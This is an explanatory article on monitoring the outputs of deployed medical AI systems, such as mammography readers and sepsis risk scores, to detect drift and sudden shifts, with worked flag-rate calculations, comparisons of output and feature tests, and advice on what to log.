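# Monitoring the outputs of deployed medical AI to detect drift and sudden shifts

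## What output monitoring is and why medical AI needs it

Output monitoring means tracking the results a medical AI system produces in everyday use and treating an unexplained change in their overall pattern as a sign that something may have gone wrong. A hospital might track the share of scans the system flags each week, or the spread of the risk scores it assigns. This doesn't require knowing patients' true diagnoses. But because the method relies on patterns across many patients, it will usually miss a single confident wrong answer caused by a garbled scan.

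Medical AI needs output monitoring because hospitals keep changing after a system is deployed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025). Developers test many such devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks. The FDA wrote in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that these methods cannot predict behaviour in a changing environment. It asked the public for practical ways to detect changes in input and output, but did not issue guidance.

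Decay is common but not universal. Guan and colleagues describe seven acute kidney injury models that kept ranking patients correctly for nine years while their predicted probabilities moved away from the real rates. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues checked a sepsis model week by week for almost six months and found no drift (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

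### What the system returns

An output is whatever the system returns for one patient or examination. It can be a number, a yes/no flag, a measurement such as kidney volume, or a piece of text. Image readers and hospital risk scores are two familiar kinds of system.

Transpara is a commercial image reader for screening mammograms. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes a version that first evens out differences in image intensity between manufacturers. Neural networks then search for calcifications and soft-tissue lesions, and the software combines their findings into suspicious regions, each scored from 1 to 100. It marks regions scoring above 60 on the image, unless the user has chosen another cut-off. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, based on the most suspicious region. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance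 across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, treat examination scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high.

The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. The software runs inside the electronic health record and uses data such as laboratory values and vital signs to give each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model, according to vendor figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

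Numbers like these, which express how likely the system rates a finding or event, are called scores. The system flags a case, for instance by sending an alert to a nurse, when the score is at or above a set threshold. The flag rate is the share of cases flagged in a given period. (Papers also call it the recall rate, alert rate or positivity rate.) Hospitals choose their own thresholds. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four US health systems, so one hospital's flag rate is a poor guide to what is normal at another.

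Judging whether the flags are right requires a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of whether a patient has the condition, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. These rates imply that about 650 of the stays with sepsis crossed the threshold, as did about 3,830 of the 30,902 without it, for a flag rate of roughly 14%. A hospital can read the flag rate from the system's log, but it needs the reference standard to separate the 650 correct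 flags from the 3,830 false alarms.

### Why accuracy is hard to watch directly

The obvious way to check a deployed system is to keep measuring its sensitivity and specificity, which requires knowing the correct answers. Sometimes these are already on record. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions a surgical risk calculator built from 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. Its developers could check every prediction because the records already showed who had died or had a complication. More often, the correct answers are hard to get. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes them as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

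In breast screening, it can take years to learn whether a mammogram was read correctly. Cancers that a screening round misses are diagnosed later as interval cancers, which Larsen and colleagues counted for 24 months after a negative examination. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening, enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported its interval cancer results in January 2026. Confirming that a woman did not have cancer can take even longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted a high-scored mammogram as clear only after two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. A clinic that waited for such results before suspecting a fault would have put two or more years of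 mammograms through the faulty system.

When a patient's record will never contain the outcome, experts must be paid to supply the correct answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an AI system for reading retinal photographs that was validated against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. A hospital probably couldn't repeat that every month.

Patients flagged by the AI tend to get further tests and unflagged patients often do not, so a hospital learns about false alarms fairly soon but about missed cases late or never. This gap is widest where the AI works alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. This removes the usual audits of disagreements between readers, and the paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays labelled normal.

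The most awkward problem is that the AI's prediction can change the outcome it is later checked against. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection. If a prediction prompts a doctor to prescribe preventive drugs and the drugs prevent the infection, the prediction looks wrong. Measured accuracy therefore understates the model's true accuracy, and the gap grows as the model helps prevent more infections.

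A model can also keep its good accuracy figures while its use harms patients, which is the central result of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on older data predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital withholds ECMO (a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body) from anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct.

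Sepsis scores have a milder form of the same problem. The reference standard that Wong and colleagues used counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a body fluid culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts those steps therefore helps create the label that evaluators later use to judge the alert.

### Inputs, outputs and accuracy

A hospital can monitor an AI system's inputs, its outputs, or how often its outputs are correct. These three kinds of monitoring have quite different requirements.

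Input monitoring requires access to the incoming data and a description of what is normal. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, set alerts at the Mayo Clinic for new scanner models and for numerical values outside the range seen before. Images are harder to compare because each contains a very large number of pixels. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, passed chest X-rays through a separate neural network to reduce each to a list of features, used statistics to shorten the list, and then looked for unusual images. Even a large change in inputs may be harmless. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that this depends on where the change falls relative to the system's decision boundary.

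Output monitoring requires a dated log of what the system returned and a baseline, meaning a set or period of outputs that the hospital has judged acceptable. Guan and colleagues express the test as

δ(P(Oₜ), P(O₀)) > ε

where P(O₀) is the distribution of outputs in the baseline period, P(Oₜ) is the distribution in the current period, δ is some measure of the distance between them, and ε is the distance that triggers an alarm. Since each case contributes only a score or a flag, the arithmetic is light. An alarm shows that the outputs have changed and leaves open whether they have become worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, makes this point about all methods that compare distributions without reference answers. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, accordingly recommends watching the distribution of predicted risks as a stand-in while true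 answers are missing, combined with periodic checks on newly collected patients.

Accuracy monitoring requires a reference standard for a representative sample of cases, including those the AI did not flag. It is the only one of the three that directly measures what patients and doctors care about. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) call on behalf of five radiology societies for monitoring after introduction "to detect drifts in accuracy". Some programmes also track the users. Luis and colleagues recorded how often readers accepted the AI's findings, because rising agreement can mean that readers have stopped checking them.

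### What can shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct answer. Researchers commonly distinguish three ways in which the two can change.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability that each answer is correct for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, where the same diagnostic rules apply to both groups.

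In a prevalence shift, the condition becomes more or less common (P(Y) changes), but diseased and healthy cases each look the same as before (P(X|Y) is unchanged). This happens, for example, when a model trained while a disease was rare is used during an outbreak.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the view of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, mentions new cut-offs for HbA1c, a blood test used to diagnose diabetes. When the cut-off changes, a patient with the same result can be reclassified from healthy to diabetic. Sepsis labels also depend on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and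 found sepsis in 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% of them.

Terminology varies between papers. Rotalinti and colleagues use "target drift" to cover prevalence shift and some changes in how hospitals label a disease. A single event can also cause more than one kind of shift. COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and also changed how likely an infected person was to die. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which adjusting a model for a prevalence shift, when the actual change was a covariate shift, made its predicted probabilities less reliable.

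### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Any of these shifts can happen quickly or slowly. In a sudden shift, the outputs jump at one point in time and stay at the new level. In gradual drift, they move steadily over weeks, months or years. Seasonal changes recur each year, even when the system is working properly. For example, an AI that reads chest X-rays may flag more of them in winter, when chest infections are more common, and fewer in spring. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* also includes temporary changes.

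Sudden shifts often have technical causes. One is new scanner software, such as the mammography upgrade that Rotalinti and colleagues connect with a threefold rise in recalls. Updates to the AI can also change its outputs. When Larsen and colleagues ran the same 117,709 examinations through two versions of Transpara, the share with a score of 2 went from 5.0% to 9.1%, while the share with the top score barely moved, from 10.1% to 10.7%. Data feeds can break too. At the Mayo Clinic, the routing software no longer recognised an MRI series after its description changed, and the weekly runs of one algorithm fell to zero. A new laboratory kit that reads slightly higher than the old one can immediately shift every risk score that uses the test. Outside events, such as the arrival of COVID-19, can also be abrupt. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues,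 2021) reports counts of sepsis alerts over a period spanning that arrival.

Gradual drift more often comes from people. Populations age, obesity rises and smoking declines. Family doctors begin to refer patients earlier, or a hospital slowly changes whom it tests. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift typically takes five to ten years and abrupt drift takes days or weeks, which leaves a wide range between the two. Equipment can also change gradually. Rotalinti and colleagues describe eye tests on light boxes whose bulbs dim over time, so patients' measured eyesight changes for no medical reason.

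Several sudden changes can look like gradual drift when their effects are combined. Suppose a hospital group has ten equally busy scanners and upgrades one a month, and each upgrade raises the flag rate on that scanner from 10% to 20%. The flag rate for the whole group climbs by one percentage point a month for ten months. The group's chart shows a gradual drift, while a separate chart for each scanner would show a single sudden step. A new guideline that clinics adopt at different times can produce the same pattern.

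### The claim of early warning

Luis and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind FAMOS, present the platform as an early warning system that lets hospitals respond before a problem harms patients. The strongest claim for output monitoring is that a change in outputs can reveal a fault before the clinicians who use the system notice it. This requires that the fault change the outputs by more than their normal variation and that the alarm come before a radiologist or nurse complains.

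## What a change in outputs can and cannot reveal

Each flag is either correct or false, so the flag rate has two parts. Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of examined patients who have the condition. The system flags a fraction of these patients equal to its sensitivity. The remaining patients, a share of 1 − π, do not have the condition, and the system wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two parts gives

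flag rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation from the law of total probability and uses it to correct disease surveys. A survey team that knows its test's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true prevalence from the share of positive results. A hospital monitoring an AI system cannot infer prevalence from the flag rate alone, because prevalence, sensitivity and specificity may all have changed since anyone last measured them, and many combinations of the three give the same flag rate.

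### A worked screening example

Suppose an AI system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads mammograms in a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer. Of every 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 women without cancer. The flag rate is 10.8%, and 11 of every 12 flags are false.

Now suppose that new scanner software lowers the specificity to 80%. The false flags double to 1,980 and the flag rate jumps to 20.7%. If accuracy had not changed, the prevalence of cancer would have to reach about 13% to explain that jump. A prevalence that high is implausible in a screening population, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the fault lies in the system or its images.

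If sensitivity halves to 45% instead, the system finds 45 of the 100 cancers but still raises 990 false flags, so the flag rate falls only to 10.35%. A drop in prevalence from 1% to 0.44% would produce the same flag rate, and so would an improvement in specificity of less than half a percentage point.

Small differences take many cases to detect. If the baseline flag rate is p₀ and the new one is p₁, the number of examinations needed is approximately

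n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The formula assumes the hospital knows the baseline rate exactly. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of examinations needed.

| What changes | New flag rate | Examinations needed |
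|---|---|---|
| Specificity falls from 90% to 80% | 20.7% | about 90 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 45% | 10.35% | about 37,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to zero | 9.9% | about 9,100 |
| Prevalence doubles from 1% to 2% | 11.6% | about 12,000 |

A clinic that reads 500 mammograms a week would collect 90 examinations in about a day and 37,000 in about 17 months. In those 17 months, the system would miss about 200 of some 370 women with cancer instead of 37. The 17-month estimate is optimistic because it requires everything else that affects the flag rate to hold steady to within half a percentage point. When Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara, the share of examinations with the top score differed by 0.6 percentage points, a larger change than missing half the cancers would cause here.

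The effect of each kind of error on the flag rate depends on prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a one-point fall in specificity raises the flag rate by 0.99 points, while a one-point fall in sensitivity lowers it by 0.01 points. An increase in false positives therefore shows up quickly in the flag rate, but an increase in missed disease may not show up at all. A loss of sensitivity is easier to detect where the condition is common. In a clinic where half the patients have it, a 45-point fall in sensitivity would take the flag rate from 50% to 27.5%, and fewer than 40 examinations would be enough to detect the change.

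A screening programme can detect a loss of sensitivity somewhat sooner by also counting very high scores, which few healthy women receive. If a stricter threshold has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, 1.59% of women score above it, and halving the sensitivity lowers that share to 1.29%. Detecting this drop takes about 13,000 examinations, a third of the earlier figure but still half a year of work for the same clinic.

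The equation also limits how far prevalence can move the flag rate. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the flag rate must lie between 10% and 90%, however rare or common the cancer is. A rate that stays reliably below 10% therefore means that accuracy has changed or the hospital's accuracy figures were wrong. Edwards and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out impossible combinations. For example, if 30% of results are positive and specificity is above 70%, sensitivity must be at least 30%. In the mammography example, this check would detect a drop in sensitivity alone only if sensitivity fell from 90% to below 10%.

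### Faults that leave the outputs unchanged

Some serious faults don't change the output distribution at all. The clearest example is a system that assigns correct results to the wrong patients. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2026) describes this kind of mix-up in an image-processing server, not an AI reader. When a user selected a patient and opened a viewing application, the server could show the previous patient's examination without warning. The notice covered 340 servers, and GE HealthCare told users to check the name, patient ID and date of birth before interpreting images.

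Suppose that a similar fault attached the mammography results to women at random. The system would produce the same scores and still flag 10.8% of women, but women with and without cancer would now be equally likely to be flagged. Sensitivity would drop from 90% to 10.8%, while specificity would drop only from 90% to 89.2%. A histogram of the scores could not reveal this, however many examinations it included, because it would be identical. The hospital would need a check that matches each result to its patient, like the one GE HealthCare asked for.

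Errors can also cancel out in the overall flag rate. In the screening example, the model stops flagging half the cancers it used to catch, which removes 45 flags per 10,000 women. If specificity slips from 90% to about 89.5% at the same time, 45 new false flags replace them and the rate stays at 10.8%. Errors can also cancel between scanners, when one begins to produce too many flags and another too few. Separate charts for each scanner would expose this. The change in the screening example might still show up in the full distribution of scores, if the missed cancers used to score higher than the new false positives do.

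Concept drift is harder to catch because the correct answers can change while the system and its inputs stay the same. A fixed model gives the same input the same score, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of scores does too. For example, switching between the three sepsis definitions that Dutta and colleagues applied changes which hospital encounters count as sepsis but does not change the sepsis model's scores.

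A more sophisticated analysis of the outputs can't remove this limitation. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that nobody can determine a model's accuracy on new unlabelled data without assumptions about how the data changed, even if they know the exact distributions of the old labelled data and the new inputs. Those assumptions must be strong enough to determine P(Y|X), the probability of each answer for a given input, in the new data. Assuming either a covariate shift or a prevalence shift is enough, but the two assumptions generally lead to different accuracy estimates.

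The screening example can show the difference. Suppose the flag rate rises from 10.8% to 20.7%.

- If this is a prevalence shift, about 13% of the women have cancer and the system is still right in 90% of cases.
- If it is a covariate shift, the programme is seeing more women whose images look suspicious to the system, but the meaning of a flag has not changed. One in 12 flagged women has cancer, as before, and one in 892 unflagged women. Then only 1.8% of the women have cancer, and the system is right in 81% of cases.

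The flag rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as whether cancer could plausibly have become 13 times as common.

### Harmless changes that move the outputs

The opposite problem is an alarm when the system is working as well as ever. Seasons are the most predictable cause. If pneumonia rises from 4% to 8% of chest X-rays in winter, a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity will flag 16.4% of all X-rays instead of 13.2%. The extra flags are mostly correct, and it would be a concern if they did not appear.

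An outbreak has the same effect, but its timing is harder to predict. It can also make some kinds of cases less common. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) report that when COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group, X-rays with hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, multiplied from March 2020, while visits for other illnesses fell. A new disease can also cause the AI to make errors. Kore and colleagues point out that a model that only learned to separate normal from abnormal X-rays may classify the new disease as normal.

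New clinics are another common cause of changes in outputs. Suppose the screening programme adds a clinic for women with symptoms, 10% of whom have cancer, and these women make up a tenth of all examinations. The system flags 18% of them, and its accuracy is unchanged. The overall flag rate rises from 10.8% to 11.5%, which takes about 15,000 examinations to detect. A monitor would therefore detect this harmless change in less than half the time it would need to detect a failure that misses half the cancers.

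If a hospital sets an alarm on the flag rate alone, with a limit tight enough to catch missed cancers, many ordinary changes in the mix of patients will also set it off. Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording known events, such as the opening of a clinic, and by comparing like with like, such as this winter with last winter, but neither step helps with a change that nobody recorded.

### Which changes output tests detect

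The examples so far have used one number, the flag rate. Researchers more often compare the whole distribution of scores. The main alternative is to compare the images themselves. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested the two methods against each other on chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States and retinal photographs from three countries.

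Their output test applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities that the model assigns to each class, measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. Their feature test uses the images instead of the model's outputs. Like FAMOS, it uses a separate neural network to turn each image into a short list of features, then measures the distance between the old and new groups. The best networks for this were self-supervised, meaning that they had learned from images without labels.

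The researchers created shifts by drawing unusual samples from the archives. In the Spanish X-rays, for instance, they raised the share of pneumonia from 4% to 20%, cut the share of women from 51% to 25%, or cut one of two scanners' share of the images from 42% to 25%. They repeated each test on 200 random samples and counted how often it detected the shift.

Output tests did best on prevalence shifts, significantly better than every feature test. This makes sense because a pneumonia model's scores should respond directly to how common pneumonia is. Feature tests did better on most changes in scanner or in the mix of men and women. The longer version of the study, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), gives more of the detection rates, and the table combines figures from both versions.

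| Change | Cases in each test | Output test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of men and women, chest X-rays | 250 images | under 5% | 85% |
| Mix of men and women, chest X-rays | 1,000 images | under 5% | 100% |
| Mix of scanners, mammograms | 250 examinations | 25% | at least 80% |
| Average of prevalence, sex and scanner shifts, Spanish chest X-rays | 1,000 images | 60% | 88% |

The feature-test figures for the sex mix and the three-shift average are for self-supervised networks. On the Spanish prevalence shift alone, the feature test detected the shift 65% of the time with 1,000 images.

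Both tests raised false alarms in about 5% of samples with no shift, so the output test's result on the sex mix was no better than chance. More images didn't help, presumably because the pneumonia scores of men and women are much alike. Output tests can detect some scanner changes, though. The output test averaged 60% across the three Spanish shifts, which would be hard to do without catching most of the scanner changes there.

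A combination of the two tests detected shifts close to 100% of the time on the Spanish X-rays with 1,000 images, and Roschewitz and colleagues also used it to identify the type of shift. This is a good reason to run both where a hospital has access to the images. But the comparison measured how often each test detected a shift, whether or not the shift did any harm. If a change in the mix of men and women leaves the model's answers just as accurate, it is arguably better for the hospital if the test doesn't flag it.

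### Whether a detected change means lower accuracy

Kore and colleagues provided early evidence that detecting a shift is a separate task from detecting a loss of accuracy. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 and a model for detecting 14 findings. They measured accuracy by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

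The average AUC stayed roughly stable through the first COVID-19 wave, although the change in the X-rays was obvious to radiologists. A test that combined images and outputs detected the change, with some delay. Kore and colleagues concluded that accuracy is a poor proxy for data drift and argued for monitoring the data as well. For a hospital that monitors outputs, the finding also means that an alarm in spring 2020 would have correctly indicated a change in the X-rays, even though the model's average accuracy had hardly changed.

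This does not prove that the model was unaffected, for two reasons. Accuracy on individual findings was more sensitive to change than the average across all 14. The "correct" answers also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have altered those reports too.

The same experiments showed how much sample size matters. Kore and colleagues added extra men to a sample to test whether the combined method would detect the change. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 40% increase, but with 500 it never came close to raising an alarm. A large hospital might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one might take months. Sensitivity also varied between patient groups in ways the researchers could not explain. With 4,000 images, the method could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it required a 30% increase for patients over 65.

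In these tests the output method was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, a better result than Roschewitz and colleagues found. One likely reason is that this model returned 14 scores per image instead of a single pneumonia score, so a change in the patients could show up in more scores.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish changes that can be detected from changes that do damage. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as making them brighter, blurrier or noisier, and gave them to two existing models. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. Feature monitoring raised an alarm in 97% of cases and output monitoring in 52%.

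They then edited the models' internal features only in directions that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. Feature monitoring raised an alarm in all six of these trials, and output monitoring raised none. The feature alarms correctly detected a change, but that change could not have affected any patient's result.

Badea and colleagues found that the size of an output change predicted the size of the damage when damage was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what was actually true. They used the shift in average predicted probability to estimate how much the score would worsen under a type of alteration held back from the fitting. The typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a simple guess based on the average damage from other alterations. Neither feature measure was more accurate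 than the guess.

For AUC, the ranking reversed. The shift in average probability had 1.6 times the error of the simple guess, while the best feature measure had 0.570 times. This is probably because AUC depends on the order of the patients' scores, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though the average changes. A measure of distance between the full distributions of predicted probabilities did almost as well as the best feature measure, at 0.585 times, so much of the weakness came from relying on the average. The two models also performed poorly on these X-rays, with average AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. A stronger model might give a different ranking.

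In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) found the same pattern in pathology, with a starker contrast. They studied PathGen-CLIP, which classifies a small image of tissue by comparing it with two written descriptions, one of tumour and one of normal tissue. Their baseline images came from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner. They then tested the model on images from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner.

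On two standard measures of distance, the images from both new hospitals differed from the baseline by about 25 times the normal variation between baseline samples. Monitoring only the inputs would have raised an alarm at both hospitals. But the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the second. On a third distance measure, the second hospital's images were about twice as far from the baseline as the first's.

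The model's confidence changed in opposite directions at the two hospitals. Guan and Zhou measured how far each predicted tumour probability lay from 0.5, averaged the distances and doubled the result, giving an index that runs from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (complete certainty). The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the first hospital, where many images ended up with a tumour probability near 0.5, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the second. A second index based on entropy, another measure of uncertainty, showed the same pattern.

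This is encouraging for output monitoring, but the evidence comes from only two hospitals. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each one, and all 20 agreed, but batches from the same hospital share its scanner and staining, so their agreement is little evidence of what would happen at a third hospital. Every batch also contained exactly half tumour and half normal images. In practice the mix varies, and the model's confidence could change simply because more difficult cases arrive.

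Garg and colleagues use a related method to estimate accuracy from a model's confidence. Using old cases with known answers, they set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the least confident 10% of cases fall below the threshold. They then estimate the error rate on new cases as the share that falls below the same threshold. Across image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

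The estimate fails when a model is confidently wrong. If a fault made PathGen-CLIP call every image normal with near certainty, its confidence index would rise towards 1 and the estimated error rate would fall towards zero, even though the model missed every tumour. The share of images flagged as tumour would drop from about half to zero, so monitoring that share would reveal the fault.

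## Choosing which outputs to record and what to compare them with

Before a hospital can test for a change in outputs, it has to decide what to save for each case, how to group the cases, and which earlier outputs to treat as normal. The decision about what to save is the hardest to reverse, because the hospital can't recover scores it didn't save, whereas it can regroup old records at any time.

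### Scores, flags and failures

The flag rate is easy to explain and reflects the work the system creates, since each flag means a recall, an alert or a second look. But it reduces every case to yes or no. Suppose a system's scores follow a bell curve and it flags 10.8% of cases. If new image processing raises every score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the flag rate rises to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 470 examinations if it tests the flag rate and about 200 if it tests the average score. The average is worse at detecting a fault that affects only a few very high scores, so it makes sense to track both.

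Hospitals should keep the raw scores even if clinicians see only flags, because thresholds change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. The researchers raised the threshold partway through, but they could still use the raw scores to calculate what each week's flag rate would have been at the old threshold. With flags alone, they could not have separated the effect of the new threshold from any other change that month.

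Any single summary of a model's outputs, such as the flag rate, can miss a change that the full distribution would show. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model's highest class probability.

For the same reason, a system that looks for several findings needs a rate for each. Suppose a chest X-ray tool flags 30% of images for at least one of 14 findings, and flags 1% of images for collapsed lung. If the tool stops detecting collapsed lungs, the overall rate falls by at most one percentage point, but the rate for collapsed lung falls to zero. The drawback of tracking each finding is more false alarms, since 14 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 51% chance of producing at least one. To reduce them, a hospital can require a larger change before each chart triggers an alarm, or track only the findings most dangerous to miss.

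For measurements such as kidney volume, the obvious quantities to track are the mean and the spread. It helps to track both because a fault that adds 10% to half the volumes and takes 10% off the rest barely changes the mean but widens the spread. Text outputs have neither, so a hospital must first convert them into something it can count.

Monitoring should also chart the share of cases with no output. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial AI to mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The AI could not process 485 of 23,298 examinations (2%) because of technical problems or incomplete images. They also had to leave out all 4,256 examinations from one site, whose machine was incompatible with the AI until September 2023. In live use, a flag rate calculated only from completed cases would look normal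 even while a site like that got no AI readings. In a draft of its monitoring guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists advised departments to make sure vendors report failure rates and processing times.

### When the vendor supplies only flags

Some products return no score. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology*, describe an eight-month silent run in South Birmingham of the mammography software Mia, which returned a decision to recall or not and marked suspicious regions. The simplest solution is for a hospital to make access to the scores a condition of purchase. If it can't get them, it can record the recall decision along with the number, size and position of the marked regions, which may shift before the rate of recall decisions does.

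A hospital can also run other models on the same images. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a group of models that runs alongside a commercial product for detecting bleeding in the skull. The models estimate how much confidence each of the product's answers deserves, and they don't need access to its internal workings. The researchers tested them on 2,919 scans.

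Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, compared three commercial products that look for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic. They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the products' score distributions:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/M(x)]

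P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. For products that return only flags, a hospital could instead track how often two products disagree.

Agreement between products is weak evidence of accuracy, though. In June 2020, during the first COVID-19 wave, the divergence between the first and third products fell from 0.515 to 0.173. Venugopal and colleagues, who work for a company in this market, suggest that the third product had been reporting too much consolidation before the pandemic, which then made consolidation common enough to match its output. Vendors also often charge per image, so running extra products costs more.

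### Details to store with each output

When a flag rate changes, the hospital will want to know where, when and in which patients. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record with nine fields for every run of a model: a header with the time and an identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, intermediate results, outputs, later outcomes and user feedback. MedLog opens the record when the run starts, so the log includes runs that fail. PACS-AI, the hospital platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), also logs the inputs, outputs, time and model version of every run.

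For an AI that reads images, the record should also identify the site, the machine and the machine's software version. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 UK mammography systems and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model. The version number doesn't fully identify a machine's settings. Among 26 Hologic machines that one physics department had followed since 2011, those in the same group of software versions had up to five different combinations of image-processing settings. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others used 150%.

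Most of this information is in the header of each image file, but manufacturers store it in different places, and Mackenzie and colleagues warn that entries can be missing or wrong. A hospital should therefore keep its own dated list of upgrades and repairs. The Royal College of Radiologists' final guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* (2026), has an appendix on the impact of AI and scanner updates. Every record should also include the AI's version, since Larsen and colleagues point out that vendors regularly update cleared products.

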